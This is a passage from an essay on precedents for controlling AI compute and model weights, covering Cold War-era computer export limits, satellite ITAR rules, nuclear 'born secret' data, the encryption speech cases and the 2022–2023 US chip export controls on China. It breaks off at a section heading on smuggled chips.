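Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, argue that such a limit makes sense only if some military problems cannot be solved well with less computing power, some country of concern has the expertise to use the extra power, and the computers have features that make them controllable. Fast computers stop meeting the last condition as they become cheap and common. By 2004 a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, around the level at which a sale to China had needed a licence eight years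 earlier. The 2002 limit equalled the rating of a popular server with 32 Intel Itanium processors.

Buyers could also link many small computers into a cluster. *Export Controls* (2000), by GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, when the licence limit was 28,000. Clusters were harder to run than a single large machine, but China and India had the expertise to build them. GAO also found MTOPS outdated because it did not account for new processor designs or clustering. By 2006 the government had replaced it with weighted teraflops.

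Raising the limit had a drawback, because older computers remained useful for weapons work. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat a frequently cited account that engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. If the government had kept the limit near that level, it would soon have been licensing office computers, but raising the limit to follow the market released machines that could do the same military work. GAO criticised the President's reports to Congress for concentrating on which computers other countries could already get and failing to assess how uses of computers at the new levels would affect American security.

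Congress slowed changes to the controls with a 1997 law that required companies to notify the government before selling computers above 2,000 MTOPS to China, Russia and similar countries. The President could raise this notification level, but had to justify the change in writing and wait six months. The level was due to reach 28,000 MTOPS in February 2001, a month after President Clinton had raised the licence limit to 85,000.

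A fixed performance limit is most useful during the short period when few companies make machines above it. It can delay a rival's access to the newest computers, but it cannot keep a particular military capability out of reach for long. Frequent reviews help the limit keep up with faster machines, but they do not address clusters built from machines that are each below the limit.

### Satellites as munitions

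In 1998 Congress took even more discretion away from the President. American satellite companies had helped investigate failed Chinese rocket launches, and members of Congress feared their advice had improved China's missiles. The defence authorisation act for 1999 moved all commercial communications satellites to the munitions list, effective March 1999. Satellite exports then came under the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which also cover missiles and fighter jets. Removing satellites from the list now required an act of Congress, although the executive could still remove other civilian goods itself.

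The American share of the satellite market fell soon afterwards. SatNews (2009) reported that Marion Blakey, head of the Aerospace Industries Association, told Congress the US share of satellite exports had dropped from about 70 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005. An Air Force study found a smaller fall in the US share of worldwide satellite manufacturing, from 63 percent in 1996–1998 to 41 percent in 2002–2005. European companies advertised "ITAR-free" satellites, which contained no controlled American parts and could therefore fly on Chinese rockets. An executive of the satellite supplier Com Dev told Via Satellite, in *ITAR* (2008), that licence delays had led his firm to buy less from American suppliers.

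The government eventually accepted much of this criticism. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) concluded that controlling widely available satellites as munitions hurt American manufacturers, with "no noticeable benefit to national security". It also pointed out that the United States learns less about foreign space programmes when foreign buyers avoid American parts. Both departments had an interest in the conclusion because they wanted the President's discretion restored, but it went against security agencies' usual preference for tighter control.

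Hoffner (2020) argues in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* that the control did not cause the decline. The American share began to recover by 2009 and reached 69 percent in 2013, while satellites were still on the munitions list. The technology crash of 2001 bankrupted several satellite operators, which is another possible explanation for the fall. The figures record revenue in the year of launch, often three years or more after the order, so the strong results of the late 1990s came partly from satellites ordered under earlier ITAR controls. The first ITAR-free satellite did not launch until April 2005, too late to explain most of the drop. By 2013 its maker's successor, Thales Alenia Space, had abandoned the ITAR-free range, and investigators had found that the range's most profitable model contained controlled American parts.

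Hoffner's timing argument convincingly counters the claim that ITAR drove American companies out of the market. But the American share might have recovered sooner without the control, so the argument does not show that it was harmless. In the Air Force survey, companies attributed $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales from 2003 to 2006 to licensing problems. That was about 17 percent of the industry's foreign sales but only about 1 percent of its total revenue. The companies had reason to blame regulation, so those figures may be high. ITAR most likely caused a moderate loss, concentrated among exporters.

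Congress restored the President's discretion in the defence authorisation act for 2013, and most commercial satellites returned to Commerce Department control in November 2014. The reform relaxed controls on sales to friendly buyers but kept the ban on sales to China that had motivated the 1998 law. The case still comes up in debates about AI. Todd Tiahrt, a former congressman who voted for the 1998 law, cited it in Townhall as a reason not to legislate new chip controls.

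### What the Wassenaar Arrangement can do

CoCom ended in 1994, partly because its members could no longer agree on which countries to restrict. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in July 1996, with Russia among the founding members. It is not aimed at any particular country. Members agree by consensus on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, and each decides for itself whether to grant a licence. They report certain sales twice a year and some licence refusals within 60 days, but one member may approve a sale that another has refused.

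The Wassenaar Arrangement can provide a common technical definition for AI chips, so that companies in different countries face similar licensing rules. It has done this for computing before. In 2003 the United States relaxed its controls on general-purpose microprocessors to match a change in the Wassenaar list, but used its national discretion to require licences for military users in China and Russia.

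The Wassenaar Arrangement cannot make a member refuse a chip sale to China, and Russia can block any new entry on its control lists because additions require consensus. Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, is not a member, although it can copy the lists into its own law. Without consensus, the Dutch and other governments that want to restrict AI chips or the machines that make them can act only through their own licensing laws.

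## Atomic secrets and encryption: controls on information

Officials can stop physical goods such as oil, computers and satellites at a port, but model weights are a file, and AI research consists largely of ideas that people can post online. Earlier American attempts to control information in peacetime are therefore a closer guide to what a government could do about them. The two most important concerned nuclear science from 1946 and encryption in the 1990s. In both, the government had to deal with the First Amendment, which bars Congress from abridging freedom of speech. Courts are most sceptical of "prior restraints", which stop someone from publishing instead of imposing a penalty afterwards, and pre-emptive controls on information usually fall into this category.

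### Secret from the start

Physicists began keeping nuclear research secret before any law required it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recounts that in 1940 Leo Szilard and other scientists started holding back papers that might help Germany build a bomb. One of the papers reported a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong, gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of.

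Congress turned this habit into law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, passed in peacetime when no other country had the bomb. The Act moved nuclear weapons work from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power. Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but Restricted Data is "born secret". It is secret from the moment it exists, even if a university researcher with no government contract works it out alone, and stays secret until the government releases it. Passing it on with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign country is a crime.

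The Act also made the Commission the sole owner of the country's fissile material, the enriched uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb. This is probably the nearest American precedent for a law on who may hold large numbers of AI chips. But the government had produced nearly all the fissile material itself, so taking ownership cost it little. Private companies own most AI chips, and the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay for any it took.

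In 1954 Congress relaxed the Act because it wanted a civilian nuclear power industry. Companies could now build and run reactors under licence and receive Restricted Data to do so, although the government owned the fuel until 1964. The test for releasing information also became easier to meet. Officials now asked whether publication would create an "undue risk", rather than whether it would harm "the common defense and security". Weapons information stayed secret, and the new law explicitly added weapon design to the definition of Restricted Data.

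It is hard to say how much the secrecy achieved. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, with help from spies. Mark and Scher point out that only nine countries have nuclear weapons and that no terrorist group is known to have one, but they say secrecy may have contributed indirectly. The difficulty of obtaining fissile material is a more likely explanation, since much of the basic physics was public before the war. Mark and Scher compare chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science, and they accept that using an AI secret takes far less equipment than using a nuclear one.

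### The *Progressive* case

Only one court has directly considered whether the government can stop a publisher from printing information that was born secret. In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, asked the Department of Energy to check the technical details of an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Officials replied that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

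In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin temporarily stopped publication on March 9 and issued a preliminary injunction on March 26. His opinion relied on two Supreme Court cases. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Court had suggested that a government at war could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships. In the Pentagon Papers case (1971), it had refused to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote in that case that the government had to show publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

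Warren decided that Morland's article met this test. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement and that a country would need a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he found that the article contained important concepts that were not public, and that it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get a bomb sooner. He said the Pentagon Papers were different because they were history, three to twenty years old, and publishing them threatened little more than embarrassment. He also had a statute to apply, unlike the judges in 1971, but he said he could have granted the injunction without one.

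The judge's main argument was what he called the "disparity of risk". A later court could correct the mistake if he wrongly silenced the magazine, but nobody could undo the nuclear war that could follow if he wrongly let it publish.

The argument is powerful, but it weakens Stewart's test considerably. The damage would have depended on another government deciding to build a bomb and then spending years on it, so it was neither certain nor immediate. Taken literally, the same reasoning would let a judge suppress anything with a small chance of contributing to a catastrophe. A government trying to stop publication of dangerous AI research would probably rely on it because it is so broad, but a court that took the word "immediate" seriously would probably reject it.

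Warren was reluctant to decide the case. He offered the parties a panel of five mediators, an idea he took from the Federation of American Scientists, which had warned that similar disputes could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. The parties did not agree. While an appeal was pending, a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter that revealed much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine printed the article in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* No higher court ruled on the injunction, and other courts do not have to follow it.

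The injunction delayed the article by about six months. The case also showed a practical weakness of suing to keep a secret, because everyone could infer from the lawsuit that Morland had got something right.

### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the State Department controlled most encryption software as a munition under ITAR. American intelligence agencies relied on reading foreign communications, and officials feared that good encryption would make this harder.

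Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he could publish it. The department told him that the program, an academic paper about it and instructions in English all needed export licences. It dropped the requirement for the paper only after he sued in 1995. The source code filled fewer than four printed pages, and it could not encrypt anything until someone added a missing component. Bernstein wrote the program partly to show that the export rules were absurd, because they controlled encryption but not the widely available functions from which a programmer could build it.

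The decision in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) depended on the difference between source code, the text that programmers write and read, and object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. A compiler translates source code into object code. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held by two votes to one that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that source code is also functional, since it can make a computer encrypt messages. The majority answered that speech does not lose its protection merely because it is also useful.

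The export rules were therefore a licensing system for speech, and the panel judged them by the safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case on film censorship:

- The censor must decide within a short, fixed period.
- The speaker must be able to get a prompt decision from a court.
- The censor must go to court to suppress the speech, and must prove the case there.

The encryption rules clearly failed on the first two, so the panel did not need to decide the third. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline. An applicant could appeal within the Commerce Department, which by then ran the system, but could not challenge the final decision in court. Officials could also refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which the panel considered hardly any limit.

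Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He agreed that academics sometimes use source code to communicate, but thought that most people who export it want to supply a working tool. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to him, but would not have struck them down for everyone.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case because he wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him that he could freely export a printed chapter of his textbook but would need a licence for an electronic copy if it contained controlled code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, agreed that the First Amendment protects source code. It was more sympathetic to the government than the *Bernstein* panel, however, and said that judges should consider what the code can do when they assess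 the government's reasons for restricting it. It pointed to "intermediate scrutiny", under which a rule must serve an important public interest and the government must show that the harms it fears are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rule will reduce them.

### Why the courts never settled it

The government loosened the encryption rules while these cases were under way. In December 1996 President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Companies had generally been limited to exporting products with 40-bit keys, but could now export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for the government to recover the keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit product had about 65,000 times as many as a 40-bit one. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let people post most publicly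 available source code without a licence, provided they told the government where it was.

These changes kept both cases from reaching a final decision. In September 1999 the full Ninth Circuit had agreed to rehear *Bernstein* and withdrawn the panel's opinion. After the January 2000 rule, it sent the case back to the trial court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that Bernstein kept objecting to the new rules but lost in 2003 because the judge held that he lacked standing to sue. The Sixth Circuit also sent Junger's case back to the trial court to consider the amended rules, but its holding that source code is protected speech still stands in the four states the court covers.

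The lawsuits were probably only one reason for the retreat. Software companies wanted to sell encryption abroad, and foreign programmers could write their own. But the government had lost before one appeals panel and was about to argue the case again, so it had a good reason to loosen its controls on source code.

### Are model weights speech?

Many writers on open AI models cite *Bernstein* as though it were binding law. CDT (2024), a civil-liberties group, told the Commerce Department that the government might have to tailor any rules on open models to the First Amendment. When the government restricted exports of Anthropic's models in June 2026, EFF, a digital-rights group that had challenged the encryption controls in the 1990s, argued that code is still speech. EFF accepted that real cybersecurity risks might justify limited rules if the government applied them evenly.

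An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, disputes the comparison between model weights and source code, because programmers write source code partly for one another, while weights function only as instructions to a machine. Mark and Scher agree. They think the First Amendment probably protects the training algorithms, which engineers write, discuss and teach, but not the weights, which nobody can read number by number. They consider weights more like object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect.

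That last step is too strong. In a footnote, the *Bernstein* court expressly took no position on object code, because Snuffle did not include any and neither side had offered evidence on how cryptographers might use it to communicate. Bernstein had submitted statements from many experts about source code, which the government did not rebut, and this evidence mattered a good deal in the case. A researcher who wanted to publish weights could offer similar evidence that other scientists need them to check results, study how a model works or build on it. A court might still decide that sharing a research tool is different from expressing an idea.

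Another Lawfare article goes much further than *Bernstein*, arguing that laws on large language models regulate pure speech because these models produce language. On that view, such laws should face strict scrutiny, the hardest test, which requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. Mark and Scher agree that text a person produces with a model is probably that person's speech. But this doesn't make the model itself speech, any more than protecting newspapers makes a printing press speech.

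Intermediate scrutiny seems the most likely test for a rule on releasing weights. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the website LessWrong, states that courts apply strict scrutiny to prior restraints on publishing code, but the Sixth Circuit's decision in *Junger* suggests otherwise. A rule based on what a model can do, such as find software vulnerabilities, resembles the concern about what code does that the court was willing to consider. A rule about the opinions a model may express would be much harder to defend. If a court decided that weights were not speech, the government would need to show only that the rule was rationally connected to a legitimate purpose.

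### What a licensing law would have to contain

Mark and Scher's paper is the most detailed attempt to apply these cases to AI. Mark works at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, both concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and they want restrictions that would survive in court. They examine two policies. The first, approval regulation, would require a developer to have a licence to train a powerful model, release its weights or sell access to it. The second is a secrecy system for AI research modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. The table shows how they expect courts to treat each kind of restriction if the First Amendment applies.

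| Restriction | Legal category | What the government would need |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy for AI research | Classic prior restraint | Proof of direct, immediate and irreparable damage |
| Licence to release a model or sell access | Administrative prior restraint | Clear criteria, quick decisions, court review, and the burden of justifying a refusal |
| Safety rule on particular content, such as instructions for biological weapons | Content-based regulation | Narrow tailoring to a compelling interest |
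| Safety rule that does not depend on content | Content-neutral regulation | A substantial relation to an important interest |

They also argue that a content-neutral licensing system might not need all the *Freedman* safeguards. The *Bernstein* panel had said that a licensing rule's purpose made no difference, but in 2002 the Supreme Court relaxed the requirements for content-neutral permits in a case about events in Chicago's parks. Lawmakers would still be wise to include the safeguards, because they can't be sure a court will consider AI safety tests content-neutral.

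Research secrecy is harder to defend. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect academic AI research, and probably commercial research too. In 1979 the government could point to the results of hydrogen bomb tests. Mark and Scher saw no comparable demonstration for AI when they wrote in September 2025, and they concluded that a court would want hard evidence. Secrecy would also be difficult to enforce, because AI researchers can share their work and test it on ordinary computers.

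An article on the legal website Just Security says that frontier models can probably generate technical information that export rules already control, whether or not anyone restricts the models' weights. Restricted Data is defined by its subject matter, so it would presumably include a bomb design written by an AI.

Mark and Scher's argument on licensing relies heavily on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). There the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups how to resolve conflicts peacefully, without requiring proof that the groups were planning an imminent attack. This suggests that a government can restrict speech because of a harm it forecasts. Mark and Scher think the argument would work better for biological weapons than for loss of control over AI, which some judges may find too abstract. But the ban in *Holder* covered only help given to or coordinated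 with listed groups, and people remained free to speak independently. A court could easily distinguish that kind of help from posting weights online, which makes them available to everyone.

### Whether Congress has already given permission

Mark and Scher also contend that no existing statute supports broad limits on AI models or research. They rely on the "major questions doctrine", under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to an Environmental Protection Agency rule meant to shift electricity generation away from coal. The agency could set emission standards for power plants, but the Court held that Congress had not clearly authorised it to restructure the energy market. Two years later, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Court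 told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

AI is plainly important enough for the doctrine to matter. Mark and Scher therefore want Congress to give an agency explicit power over model releases and research. Each of the agency's policies would have to fall clearly within the power the statute granted, but the statute would not have to list them all. They consider the Defense Production Act, which Congress designed to secure supplies, too risky a substitute.

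They also want Congress to exempt the new agency from much of the usual procedure. The White House can take up to 90 days to review a major rule before it is published and another 90 before it becomes final, with 30 to 60 days of public comment in between. These steps can take up to eight months, not counting the time needed to write the rule and answer the comments. Clearance for a new reporting form can take more than 200 days. The law already allows shortcuts for military and foreign affairs, and for urgent cases. Congress could remove these delays and still give each applicant a quick decision and a hearing in court.

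The best answer to Mark and Scher on authority comes from export law. Cremean (2025) argues in *AI Export Controls* that Congress deliberately drafted ECRA broadly so that agencies could apply it to new technologies, and that courts will uphold their decisions. Posting weights online makes them available abroad, and the encryption rules of the 1990s treated such a posting as an export. BIS can amend the exclusion for published software because it is in the bureau's own regulations, whereas IEEPA's exemption for informational materials is in the statute itself. On this reading, Congress has already let BIS restrict open releases. The bureau chose not to when it created an export category for model weights in 2025, saying that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks.

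This answer is fairly convincing for weights that leave the country, though Cremean doubts that most controls on AI software would work. It does not extend to licensing training inside the United States or keeping a company from using a model at home, so Mark and Scher are probably right that Congress would have to act on those. It also leaves the First Amendment problem unsolved. ECRA's exemption from ordinary judicial review protects controls on chips, but the lack of court review was one of the main reasons the *Bernstein* panel struck down the encryption rules.

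## The October 2022 controls on chips for China

The first large pre-emptive control on AI compute began with private letters to two companies. On August 26, 2022, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export its A100 chip, or the forthcoming H100, to China or Russia. The requirement took effect immediately and covered computers containing the chips, according to the company filing reproduced in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to 'transition' operations out of China*. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, had to stop sending its top AI chip, the MI250, to China but could keep selling the slower MI100. The government made no formal announcement. Investors found out on August 31, when Nvidia disclosed that it could lose up to $400 million in sales, as McGregor reported in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales* (2022).

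Nvidia received an is-informed letter, which binds only the company it is sent to. BIS can send one if it sees an unacceptable risk that goods will reach military users in China, Russia or a few other countries, though it rarely does, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Global Trade & National Security's Trade Matters Newsletter* (2022). This route is fast because BIS doesn't have to write a general rule or name a forbidden customer, but it leaves little time to find out what else the letter will stop. By September 1 the government had authorised the exports Nvidia needed to finish developing the H100 and had let the company fill orders through its Hong Kong facility for another year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US Govt Approval for H100 Circuit Exports* (2022). Officials had apparently not decided in advance how to handle an American chip whose development depended partly on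 work in China.

### A rule without prior comment

On October 7 BIS issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a general rule in interim final form. It took effect in stages by October 21, before public comments closed on December 12. BIS relied on ECRA, so President Biden did not have to declare an emergency.

BIS said it aimed to restrict China's access to advanced computing for military modernization, including nuclear weapons, and for surveillance. ECRA did not require BIS to show that any particular chip had ended up in a weapon, and BIS relied on broader findings in the rule. In 2015 the US government had concluded that a Chinese military university built two supercomputers with American processors, and it believed China used them for work on nuclear explosives. In 2021 US intelligence agencies forecast that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within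 a decade. BIS also cited "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of removing barriers between civilian and military research, which makes it hard for exporters to tell military buyers from civilian ones. These findings are good evidence that China's military wanted advanced computers, but weaker evidence of how much difference AI chips in particular would make.

BIS gave two independent reasons for skipping the usual notice, comments and waiting period. ECRA exempts export rules from all three, and the general law on rulemaking does the same for rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function. BIS would need the second exemption only if the first failed. BIS could also have used a part of ECRA that Congress wrote for emerging technologies, which requires notice and comment, but it said the need was too urgent.

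A year later, in a second rule, also called *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS explained why it had acted so quickly. Six months' notice would have helped companies adjust, but Chinese buyers could have used the time to acquire chipmaking machines and stockpile supercomputer parts. The speed caused confusion. Commenters raised 78 topics, and one complained that only a small group of specialists could understand the rule. BIS rejected that complaint but admitted that its formula for a chip's speed was ambiguous, and rewrote the formula.

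### Which chips, and where they are made

The rule required a licence to send a chip to China if it met both of these conditions:

- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, adding up all its connections in both directions.
- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length, came to 4,800 or more.

BIS later refined the second measure and renamed it TPP. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, slightly fewer than the A100, reaches 4,800. BIS included the connection speed because chips that train a large model together constantly exchange results, so a fast chip with slow connections seemed much less useful. BIS adopted a presumption of denial for most license applications, but considered applications case by case for chipmaking equipment going to plants in China owned by American or allied companies.

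A rule that covered only shipments from the United States would have missed most of these chips, because Nvidia designs them in California but has them made in Taiwan. BIS therefore used the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to some goods made abroad. The new version covered a foreign-made chip if it reached the performance limits, the seller knew it was going to China, and either the chip itself or the essential equipment in the factory that made it was the direct product of certain American technology or software. Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, point out that every chip factory uses at least some American equipment, so in practice the rule covered every chip in the world that met the first two conditions.

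BIS added a similar rule for parts going into Chinese supercomputers. It also added a stricter one for 28 Chinese organisations already on its Entity List of foreign buyers who need special licences. These organisations included the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii and several national supercomputing centres.

The United States can make foreign companies obey such a rule mainly because they want to keep buying American tools and software. Companies that learn to do without these products lose their main reason to obey. Rasser and Wolf, who supported the controls, accepted that some companies might start designing American parts out of their products, as European satellite makers had done.

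### American engineers in Chinese factories

The October rule also restricted what Americans could do in China. ECRA lets BIS restrict how "US persons" (American citizens, permanent residents and companies) support work on weapons of mass destruction, even when no American goods are involved. BIS told them that helping a Chinese factory make advanced chips could amount to such support, so they now needed a licence. This applied to factories making advanced memory chips or making logic chips (which do calculations) at 16 or 14 nanometres and below. Without a licence, an American engineer could no longer service a Japanese machine in such a factory, and an American manager could not approve a delivery of parts to it.

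Rasser and Wolf expected this restriction to do outsized damage because chipmaking machines need constant maintenance. But it did not stop Dutch or Japanese engineers working for non-American companies from doing the same job.

This was probably the weakest part of the rule legally. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) calls BIS's reasoning novel. Congress had listed weapons, and BIS extended the list to factories whose products might help someone design a weapon. In 2023 BIS acknowledged that some restricted activities might have nothing to do with weapons, and said that anyone who thought so could argue the point in a licence application. A company would have struggled to make that argument in court, because ECRA excludes most judicial review.

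### The H800 and the 2023 revision

A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded both limits, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by keeping a chip below one of them. It made the H800 for the Chinese market. This chip calculated as fast as the H100, but Nvidia cut its connection speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. The A800 was a similar version of the A100. Slower connections delay training, but programmers can reduce the delay by having chips calculate while they wait for data. BIS later concluded that some chips outside the controls offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

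In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence whatever its connection speed, which was enough to catch the H800. BIS also added a test to prevent the next workaround, in which a buyer would combine many smaller chips that each fell below the limit. It used performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

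The area used to calculate density counts only the parts of the chip made with advanced manufacturing processes. A chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800 came under the full control if its density was at least 5.92. If a designer divided an H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the main limit of 4,800, but its density would still be about 19, so all four would need a licence. The designer would have to divide the H100 into at least ten chips to get each below 1,600. A buyer would then have to connect ten times as many chips and would lose much of the gain to communication between them.

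BIS put a lighter control on a middle group of chips. Exporters could send these to China without an individual licence if they notified BIS beforehand and it did not object. This group included chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Connection speed (GB/s) | Performance density | Over the 2022 limits? | Over the 2023 limits? |
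|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

Nvidia designed the H20 after the revision, and it fell just short of both tests for the middle group. As with the octane limit on Japan's fuel, the seller knew from the threshold exactly what it could still supply. ITIF's *Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* (2025) describes the H20 as comparable to the H100, which is misleading for training, since the H20's TPP is only 15 percent as high. But the H20 had more memory than the H100 and proved very good at inference (running a finished model), whereas BIS had written its limits mainly with training in mind. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 too, and Nvidia reported a cost of $5.5 billion.

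The 2023 rule also required licences for exports to many countries through which chips might reach China, and to Chinese companies' operations outside China. BIS had learned that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad.

### Military use or a lead

Three weeks before the first rule, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, gave a broader reason for export controls than the one BIS published. He said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022) that the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. Kevin Wolf, the export lawyer who wrote with Rasser, called the speech "a transformational document" in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*.

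American law already banned exports to China that the seller knew were for weapons, as well as chips designed for military use. The October rule covered ordinary commercial chips and every buyer in China, including universities and online shops. BIS could justify this on military grounds by arguing that under military-civil fusion any buyer might pass its chips, or what it learned from them, to the armed forces. The argument has some force, but a control based on it has nearly the same scope as one with the different aim of holding back China's entire AI industry.

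Officials also mixed the two aims. In a 2023 document, BIS said that the controls were not protective trade measures and that they were consistent with Sullivan's policy. That December, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said of China, "No way are we going to let them catch up" (quoted by Allen and Goldston). ECRA allows controls that preserve American military superiority, so a lead with military value is a lawful aim under the statute. A purely commercial lead would be harder to defend, particularly under trade law, which China used to challenge the controls.

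The aim of the controls also determines what would count as success. If the aim is to weaken China's military, most of the evidence is secret. If it is to keep a US lead in AI, anyone can compare public American and Chinese models, but the lead would have to be maintained indefinitely.

### Act early, wait or leave the trade alone

Rasser and Wolf argued that October 2022 was the right time for the controls. China depended on foreign machines to make advanced chips, and American, Dutch and Japanese companies supplied 90 percent of those machines. The H100, a large improvement on the A100, was just coming onto the market. To wait for a better moment, officials would have had to forecast China's progress, which China was increasingly hiding. Chips might also give the United States less leverage if researchers found ways to train good models with less computing power.

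Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the main argument for waiting in CNAS's *Decoupling Wastes U.S. Leverage on China* (2023). He thought the ability to deny China chips was becoming exponentially more valuable, and that the United States should keep China dependent so that it could cut off supplies when it really needed to. A threat to stop sales works only while sales continue, because once they stop, the buyer has a strong reason to find another supplier and little to lose by doing so.

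Others would have left the chip trade with China alone. *Better for China To Be Reliant On Us Than Self-Sufficient* (RealClearMarkets, 2025) argues that the controls sped up the Chinese progress they were supposed to slow, by pushing companies and the state to build a domestic chip industry. ITIF accepts keeping advanced chips out of China's military systems, but argues that blocking chips like the H20 shuts American firms out of a market and makes room for Chinese competitors. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* reports that critics also blame the controls for lost research money and for China's retaliatory limits on rare earths, but rejects the critics' conclusion.

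Both Scharre's case and the case for acting early draw on the growth in training compute. In 2022, by Rasser and Wolf's account, the amount used in a model's final training run was doubling about every ten months. Over three years that comes to:

2^(36/10) ≈ 12

At that rate, a stock of chips that could train one leading model in 2022 would provide about a twelfth of what a leading model needed in 2025. An early embargo therefore becomes more effective as the buyer's old chips fall behind. An embargo that started in 2025 would deny the buyer twelve times as much computing power per model, but in the meantime the buyer could have bought far more chips, and stockpiled still more if it saw the embargo coming. Waiting is the better choice only if the seller can cut off supplies suddenly and the buyer has not prepared, and a public strategy of keeping China dependent would have given it a reason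 to prepare.

Selling chips keeps a buyer dependent on its suppliers, whereas advanced chipmaking machines help it make its own. A government that wanted to preserve its leverage could therefore have kept selling chips and restricted only the machines. Washington had partly done this by working with the Dutch to keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, but the October rule restricted both chips and machines. The case for acting early is strong for machines, because one already in a Chinese factory can produce chips for years.

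People also disagree about how soon AI will matter militarily. If the decisive years are close, leverage saved for the 2030s is worth little, but if they are far off, a rival has time to build its own chip supply. The forum post *Chip Production Policy Won't Matter as Much as You'd Think* argued that chip policy would come too late if powerful AI arrived soon, though its author later accepted that export controls would probably matter.

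### What DeepSeek trained on

The best evidence on timing comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Allen and Goldston write that it trained a leading open model, released in May 2024, on A100 chips it had reportedly stockpiled before the October 2022 rule. It trained its better-known R1 model on H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China without a licence until BIS revised the limits in October 2023. When R1 attracted worldwide attention in January 2025, the Nasdaq index fell 3.1 percent in a day.

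DeepSeek used chips that were legal when it bought them, so its success with R1 is better evidence of gaps in the rule than of what a complete embargo would have done. Many people nonetheless took R1 as proof that export controls do not work. An earlier rule would have reduced the stock of A100s, while a six-month notice period in 2022 would have increased it. A rule without the connection test would have blocked the H800. DeepSeek's results are also evidence for Rasser and Wolf's warning that better methods could reduce the need for compute, which is a reason not to delay controls.

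The case does not prove that the controls had no effect, because DeepSeek might have trained a better model, or the same one sooner, with unlimited access to H100s. It also does not prove that an earlier ban would have stopped the company, since it might have rented chips abroad or bought smuggled ones.

### Smuggled chips and legal ones

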